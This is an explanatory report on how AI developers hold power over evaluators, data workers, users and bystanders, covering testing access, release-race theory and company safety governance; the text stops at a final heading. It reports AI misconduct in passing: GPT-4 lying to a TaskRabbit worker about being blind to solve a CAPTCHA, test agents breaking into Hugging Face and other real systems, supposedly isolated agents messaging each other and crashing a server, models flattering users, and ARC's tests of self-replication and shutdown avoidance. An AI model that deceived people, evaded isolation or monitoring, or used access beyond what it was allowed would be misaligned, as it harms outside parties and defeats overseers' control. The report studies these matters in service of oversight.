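# Trust and power between AI developers and the people who test, use or are affected by their systems

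## Who builds, who tests and who is exposed

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and controls access to them. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. A developer usually decides which dangers to test its models for, which outsiders may help test them, what those outsiders may publish, when a model goes on sale and how staff may use it before then. These decisions affect many other people, who have little control over them.

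*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. Users, insurers, investors and policymakers mostly cannot see how a developer builds, tests and safeguards a frontier model, even though the results affect them.

### The parties

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices without working for the developer. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, September 2026). This report often mentions two nonprofits, METR and SecureBio. METR studies what models can do on their own and how well developers control them, and SecureBio tests models for biological knowledge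 that someone could misuse.

Governments test models too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024, brings together public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union to work on shared methods of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States among the members. Governments also buy AI systems and write the laws that bind developers.

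Paid raters label training data and judge models' answers, for example by checking whether a chatbot gives false information or instructions for violence. They seldom work for the developer directly. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Margarida Silva of the Dutch research organisation SOMO found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies. The Oxford-based project Fairwork had assessed four of the 30, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. One of the intermediaries, Scale AI, called Fairwork's method too subjective. Another, Appen, told SOMO it had since raised its rates.

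A developer's employees see more than outsiders do, but they depend on the company for their income and often for permission to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that one former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on risk. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Users are the people and businesses that choose to work with the released product. Bystanders are people or organisations affected by a test or release who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early example. During a test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it was not and that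 it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. In 2026 the bystanders included companies, when AI agents under test broke into outside systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

### What testers test, and what developers publish

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. The product people use adds instructions, tools and filters to the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its development. Developers keep training after they save a checkpoint, so outside evaluators may test a different model from the one the public gets.

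The safeguards may also differ, sometimes for good reason. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off. This kind of test measures what the model can do if someone gets past the filter, but not how well the filter works, so SecureBio asks developers both for versions without safeguards and for versions as close as possible to the planned product.

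Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, and gave them successive snapshots of the model during development. The developer normally picks the red teamers, and its choice shapes what they find. OpenAI acknowledged that for GPT-4 it had drawn mostly on highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it expected this selection to favour risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

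The public usually learns the results from a system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. These cards can give few details of how testers reached a result, according to NPR, so some evaluators publish full reports of their own.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test finds them. By February 2025, METR's list of these policies covered eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote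 that threshold and, in 2026, assessed its own Astra model against it.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations, including models it has not released. Staff often work with less restricted versions than the public gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, which companies use in research and development. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used inside the companies before release. One of the most consequential uses of such models is to help build their successors. A test just before public launch therefore comes after internal use has begun. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Beth Barnes, who led the group that became METR, argued that use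 inside a lab could be almost as risky as public release, and that a developer should have to pass a safety evaluation before it builds a much larger model.

### Four things the developer holds

The developer has four advantages over the people who test, use or are affected by its system: it knows more about the system, controls access to it, has more money, and can end the relationship.

Lack of information is the hardest disadvantage for outsiders to overcome. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks. Only OpenAI has those tasks, so readers must take the comparison largely on trust. People within a company can lack information too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch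 from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Toner took part in the board's later attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and was giving her side of that dispute.

Developers control evaluators' access to a model, and that access limits how much a test can find. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio and several other evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR, which reported the case, also quoted Dave Kasten of the testing group Palisade Research as saying that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

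Evaluators can depend on AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million from elsewhere. But it gets free use of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. The firms that employ raters are far more dependent, because AI developers supply their revenue. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it would end their contract, and Appen cut at least 100 jobs. The announcement came a year after American raters on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Silva notes that Google gave efficiency as its reason for ending the contract.

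A developer's power to end the relationship affects every other part of it. In 2022 Nathan Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, joined the red team for GPT-4 and by his own account tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week. He says in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for release, and the staff would not say. He discussed this with friends in safety research and then with a member of the board. By his account, OpenAI then removed him from the red team because he had been talking to people outside the company. Only his side of this is public, and a company that gives outsiders access to a secret product has an obvious interest in discretion. Present-day contracts state the power explicitly. For example, the terms of OpenAI's programme for biology researchers let the company suspend or end a customer's access "in its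 sole discretion".

Developers have a fair case for keeping much of this control. A stolen frontier model could cause great harm, training methods are trade secrets, and every outsider with access is one more target for thieves. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper outside scrutiny but accept that many details should stay confidential. They would have auditors examine those details under strict terms and publish only the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also sees value in outside assessments "where appropriate", and much of the disagreement is about who judges what is appropriate.

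Evaluators can help design a test without controlling the resources needed to run it. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, funding and model access it requires. They also coded twelve African evaluation projects. Groups that designed their own tests but did not control those resources had at most partial independence. The sample is small and the projects are known mainly from published documents, but the distinction applies equally to a well-funded evaluator in California that depends on a developer for access to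 the model.

### How outside testing began

The practice of recruiting outside experts to test AI models is only a few years old. In one of the first cases, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began that month to recruit outside experts, eventually more than 50. They included a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The team left ARC in 2023 and took the name METR that December.

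ARC tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help, by earning money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. The team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. A human carried out its web-browsing commands. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. When GPT-4 failed, the team considered whether a slightly different tool would have let it succeed, supplied the tool and tried again. Staff also picked the best of several outputs and sometimes corrected the model's mistakes by hand. Barnes explained that some of this help made up for the team being unable to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task).

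GPT-4 proved ineffective at the task, but ARC had tested earlier versions of the model. The final version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged this in the document that accompanied the release, writing that ARC would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning of its own, before anyone could reliably judge the released model's abilities.

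ARC did similar early work on Anthropic's Claude. The team did all of this work under confidentiality agreements and was neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed to consider its findings when deciding whether to release the models. METR later asked people not to describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations, said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and denied that it had provided meaningful oversight.

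Outside evaluators have since gained more access to AI developers, but their bargaining position has changed less. In 2026 METR published summaries of its own pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and its staff spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and, later, another three weeks attacking those at OpenAI. Anthropic has also agreed to host an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) urges all frontier developers to start hosting them. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still found that deeper access came through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

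### What to ask about a test or a release

Anyone judging such a decision can start by asking who made it, what they knew, who could have stopped it and who could have objected publicly. What they knew includes which version the testers had, how long they had it and which safeguards were on.

OpenAI made the decision to release GPT-4. It knew how earlier versions had done on ARC's tasks, though Labenz writes that the board member he approached in late 2022 had seen a demonstration but never used the model. ARC had no power to stop the release and no right to publish its findings. Labenz waited about a year before he told his story. He explained that he did not want to advertise criminal uses of the model and had worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

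## Why developers misjudge their own systems

Competent and well-meaning developers will still release some models that they should have held back. One reason is that several companies can each decide alone to release a model, and by simple probability, the more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the risk. Another is that each company loses business if a rival releases first, though the argument that this leads to bad releases relies on economic theory with debatable assumptions. Power may also make people trust their own judgement too much, but the evidence comes from psychology experiments that other researchers have questioned.

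### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose several developers could each release a model with a risky new ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and each will release it if they estimate that the good would outweigh the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a group will release too often, even if every member cares only about the common good and nobody's estimates are biased. They called this the unilateralist's curse. Because any developer can act alone, the one with the highest estimate of the net benefit decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction and pay too much.

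In this model, an action has a true value that nobody knows, which is positive if the action does more good than harm. Each of N parties estimates this value with a random error of its own and acts if the estimate is above zero. If each party has probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will release the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it is about 58%, and with ten it is about 82%. A larger group's average estimate is usually more accurate, but its highest estimate is less accurate.

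The table compares rules that five developers might follow. It includes a beneficial release, with a true value of +1, because a rule that blocked every release would prevent all harm but be useless.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One developer exists and decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five may release | 58% | over 99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
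| Any one of five may release, but only if its estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |

Under majority rule, the middle estimate determines the result, so one very optimistic developer cannot decide it alone. Alternatively, each developer can set a higher threshold for release, discounting its own optimism because its decision makes a difference only if all the others have held back. This works less well against harmful releases than majority rule, but it needs no meeting or vote.

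The threshold of 0.83 applies only to this example. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for parties who do not know the true value but think it equally likely to be good or bad. It was 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. They acknowledge that real estimates are rarely this neat, so they also propose a simpler norm, "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer that followed this norm could still believe its model was safe while accepting the group's decision to wait.

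Checks on developers can also block beneficial releases. In the last row of the table, where five parties each have a veto, a beneficial release is blocked more often than it goes ahead, because the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

A vote also requires someone to choose the voters. If only those able to carry out an action may vote, the group leaves out anyone who decided long ago that the action was unwise and never acquired the means. A vote among frontier developers would leave out people who thought frontier models too dangerous to build, as well as nearly everyone whom the release affects. A developer that intends to go ahead whatever the result could also vote to hold its rivals back.

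In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers are commercial rivals, so they would find it harder to reach and trust a similar agreement.

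#### Shared errors

The figures above assume that developers make their mistakes independently. In practice they may use the same benchmarks, read the same research and hire the same testing firms. One supplier's mistake can then distort many tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in tests that a single outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

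If the five developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them makes the harmful release falls from 58% to about 41%. But majority rule becomes less effective, because the chance that at least three of the five agree to the release rises from 3% to about 11%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the five behave like one developer, and the chance of release is 16% under every voting rule. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it comes from someone with different methods and data.

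The theory also assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption often fails for AI releases, since one developer may sell access to a model behind strong safeguards while another lets anyone download it. The curse applies most clearly to irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous method or making a powerful model available for download.

#### When acting alone has been right

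The main objection to this caution is that people who defied their peers have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. If Ellsberg had deferred to those people, the public would not have learned what the papers contained.

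They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, such as Thomas Austin's decision in 1859 to release a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, where they became a ruinous pest. They add that the right group to consult may be wider than the group able to act, and that many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Finally, they argue that the curse can be real and still do good on balance if something else makes people too timid. Scholars of past centuries, for example, may have deferred to authority so much that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective.

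The last reply seems the strongest, and it is a reason to treat developers differently from their employees. Employees who speak out risk losing their jobs and friends, so too few may do so. But a developer that releases a model early can expect customers and investors to reward it.

### The race to release first

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, built a mathematical model of that reward. In it, two firms each develop an AI system that improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Waiting raises what customers will pay but postpones the income. A firm without a rival would release its system when these effects balance. With a rival, the first to release gets more than half the market, because customers build on its product and find it costly to switch.

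If both firms plan to release on the same day, they would split the market equally, so either could gain by releasing a day earlier. The other then has a reason to release a day before that. The planned date keeps getting earlier until a firm would earn as much by letting its rival go first and releasing a better system later.

Qi gives formulas for a simple case in which quality rises from 0 towards 1 and the harm to society is the square of the gap between quality and 1. Suppose that quality follows the curve 1 − e^(−t), where t is the time in years, and that firms discount future income at 10% a year. A firm on its own would wait about 2.4 years and release a system with a quality of 0.91. If two firms compete and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after about nine months, at a quality of 0.51, and does nearly 30 times as much harm as the lone firm's.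 Each firm also earns a fifth less than if both had waited, but neither can safely wait unless it can rely on the other's promise to do the same.

The preprint's formulas imply that one firm should release at this early moment and the other later, although its text states that both release then. If both did, each would get half of the market for a poor product, and either would do better to wait and follow. This does not affect the central result, that the first release comes too early.

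Companies sometimes behave as the theory predicts. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. These cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because a company can also blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway.

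However, a company that has a lead can apparently give up some of it and survive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until their general release in June, while it strengthened its safeguards against hacking. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The blogger thezvi, who reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that Anthropic had made sacrifices but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

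#### Would compulsory delays backfire?

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period would make matters worse. If a law required firms to declare a system finished and then wait three months before releasing it, without making changes, Qi argues that they would declare it finished three months earlier to keep the same release date. The public would then get a system with three months' less work in it.

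The formulas do not support this step. A waiting period that applies to both firms delays all their possible income by the same amount, so it does not change which choice pays best. Each firm should still finish its system at the same time as it would without the rule, then release it three months later. The delay would neither improve the system nor make it worse. Qi's warning is more convincing when one competitor is not subject to the rule. A firm that expects a foreign rival to launch on a certain date might well submit an unfinished system to match it.

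The theory also leaves out that a delay can reduce harm even if the developer changes nothing, because other people can use the extra time. Amodei defended the Mythos delay by saying that many companies used those months to secure their systems before anyone could buy access to a model that was good at hacking.

The assumption that a system stays unchanged during review comes from the regulation of medicines, where a company cannot change a drug's formula while officials assess it. But AI developers often keep training a model after giving testers a copy. Regulators could let developers make safety fixes during a review, although testers might then have to repeat some of their work.

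A more basic weakness is the assumption that better systems do less harm, and that a fully developed one does none. This is reasonable for faults such as false answers but not for misuse, because a model with more knowledge of biology is also more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. More time spent on training can then increase the danger, and only time spent on safeguards reduces it. The theory also doesn't cover internal use, which can begin long before release.

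Qi favours a minimum standard that every system must meet before release. If regulators set it at the right level, firms gain nothing by rushing. Such a standard is hard to define, however, and Qi notes that a vague one may only delay release. Voluntary promises to wait can also work, provided each firm can see whether the others are keeping theirs. Taxes on harm help only partly, because they do not remove the advantage of being first. Qi also finds that adding competitors makes the race worse. The unilateralist's curse suggests the same, so measures that increase competition between developers may reduce safety.

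### Power and confidence

The people who run AI companies receive many warnings and must decide which ones to act on. Psychologists have studied whether power makes people worse at such decisions. *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reported five experiments. Three used power priming, in which some participants recalled a time when they had power over someone else, to make them feel powerful. The fourth measured how much power participants had at work, and the fifth assigned participants to roles with more or less power. Power led participants to make overconfident decisions, which cost them money. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent in the area they controlled.

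*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies on power and advice taking. In the first, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In the other three, participants could revise their own judgements after seeing someone else's. People with more power took less advice, and this seemed to be partly because they were more confident. In the last study, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

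Ignoring advice can lead to worse decisions even when the adviser is no wiser than the person deciding. In the earlier example, a single developer has a 16% chance of making a harmful release with a true value of −1. Averaging its own estimate with an equally accurate and independent one from outside would reduce that chance to about 8%. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, although some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

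Psychologists have since become more doubtful about experiments of this kind. In *The Problem of Demand Effects in Power Studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) warned that participants may guess what a priming study is about and behave as they think the researchers expect, and urged their colleagues to use other methods. A larger test also cast doubt on a related technique, in which people adopt an expansive posture to feel powerful. In *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the original 42-person study with 200 participants and found that the posture made people say they felt more powerful but did not make them take more risks.

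These doubts apply less to the survey of professionals, which involved no priming and took its measure of advice-taking from coworkers. But a survey cannot show that power caused the behaviour, because confident people who rely on their own judgement may win more promotions.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to AI developers. In a laboratory task, the powerful participant knows no more than the adviser, but a developer knows far more about its model than most outsiders do and will sometimes be right to reject their advice. The findings are a reason to make developers record the advice they reject and explain why, but not to assume that they are wrong.

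### How Anthropic's judgements have fared

Few developers have let outsiders closely check their conclusions about risk. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which publishes risk reports and has asked METR to review several of them. A more secretive company would have fewer known mistakes, so this evidence cannot show whether Anthropic's judgement is better or worse than its competitors'.

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found fault with its arguments. METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed, with one main reservation, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. The following March, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 but called several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the public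 having used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence Anthropic could not have had when it decided to release the model.

Anthropic's report of February 2026 had a more serious weakness. It concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic judged what the model could do mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer scales had too few levels, and people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests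 of the model.

#### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's longer *Risk Report* (August 2026) dealt with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked "strong covert capabilities", that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

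In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less faith in Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

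Their reason for agreeing matters because limited ability protects people only until the models improve. The review therefore gives little reason to expect the next model to be equally safe, though someone who read only the conclusion might expect that. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could veto or redact their text, but they reported that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

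Preparing records to share with outsiders can also help a developer find its own mistakes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's actions for cases where the model had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Staff later assembled transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

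#### How fast AI was speeding up the work

The largest misjudgement on record is about the pace of Anthropic's own progress. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data from the company and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

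Anthropic's August report had understated this acceleration, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR still agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A company that underestimates how fast it is progressing is likely to start its tests and precautions too late.

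METR gave two reasons why its estimate could be too high, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The gains might be confined to tasks that a computer can grade, with less improvement on messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent jump look larger than it was.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

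Outsiders also misjudged the pace. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Neither had a product to sell, so overconfidence and commercial pressure cannot fully explain Anthropic's error. But METR had made its forecast without Anthropic's internal data, and it changed its mind after seeing them. Anthropic had its internal data when it wrote the August report, but that report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR's estimate also drew on later results.

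## Who inside the company can stop a test or a release

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has usually had the final say on releasing a model, often after advice from staff. OpenAI also has a board committee that can halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally delayed models twice. Internal tests get less scrutiny. There is no public evidence that the committee knew about the test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face before the attack was over.

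### From a trained model to a release

#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, which judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or the "Critical" threshold. Models that reach High in biology or hacking need safeguards against misuse before release, and those that reach Critical need safeguards during development as well. The group then reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

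The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and can demand reports and review decisions. Altman was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He left that September, and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had told governments that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

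Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the advisory group and the board committee "may" look at the results. A team could therefore move a model to the next stage without either body looking at them.

#### Anthropic

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They received reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, which they shared with the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the officer in 2024.

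The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) added risk reports, in which the company explains why it is going ahead with a model. When the explanation relies on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose, both the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

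The trust is a small body of outsiders, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. It appoints its own members, who hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained when Bernanke joined. Since April 2026 it has received regular briefings, and it can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

The trust's greatest power is to elect most of the board, which can replace the chief executive, but this is too slow to stop a particular release. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reported that the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the other directors. The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee.

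#### Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a listed dangerous ability needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A governance body inside Google must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The February 2025 version named three councils that might carry out such reviews, all made up of people who work for Google.

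| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Test results and safeguard reports | Advises | Chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI nonprofit | Reports it requests from management | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Unclear, because the contract is secret |
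| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2 rules) | Anthropic | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Decides with the chief executive | Board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Briefings and risk reports | Mostly advises, but must approve some decisions based on marginal risk | Under rules described in 2023, a large majority of shareholders could change its powers |
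| Google DeepMind's review councils | Google | Safety cases | Must approve the safety case | Not published |

### Decisions that escape review

These procedures mostly concern releases, but a model can do damage long before it is released. OpenAI's advisory group judges a model from its test results, so it can't assess the model until someone has started testing it.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique by lawyers and advocates from two groups that monitor OpenAI, describes the events before the Hugging Face attack. From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read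 models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

So staff had at least two clear chances to stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone told Kolter's committee about either. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces this problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

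OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that checks for permission each time before a research model produces output. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. People or a monitoring model can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request. These details come from The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This is a much better check on internal tests than OpenAI had in June, provided someone other than the team running the job approves the safety case.

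The documents that companies write to satisfy the law can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 companies' policies, notes that new laws increasingly rely on such frameworks to hold developers to account. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with such laws. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. But Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise the company for breaking the new framework, which largely covers models used outside the company. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who signed that critique, has made a similar complaint about Anthropic, writing in a list reproduced by thezvi that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

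### How the checks have held under pressure

#### OpenAI's board in November 2023

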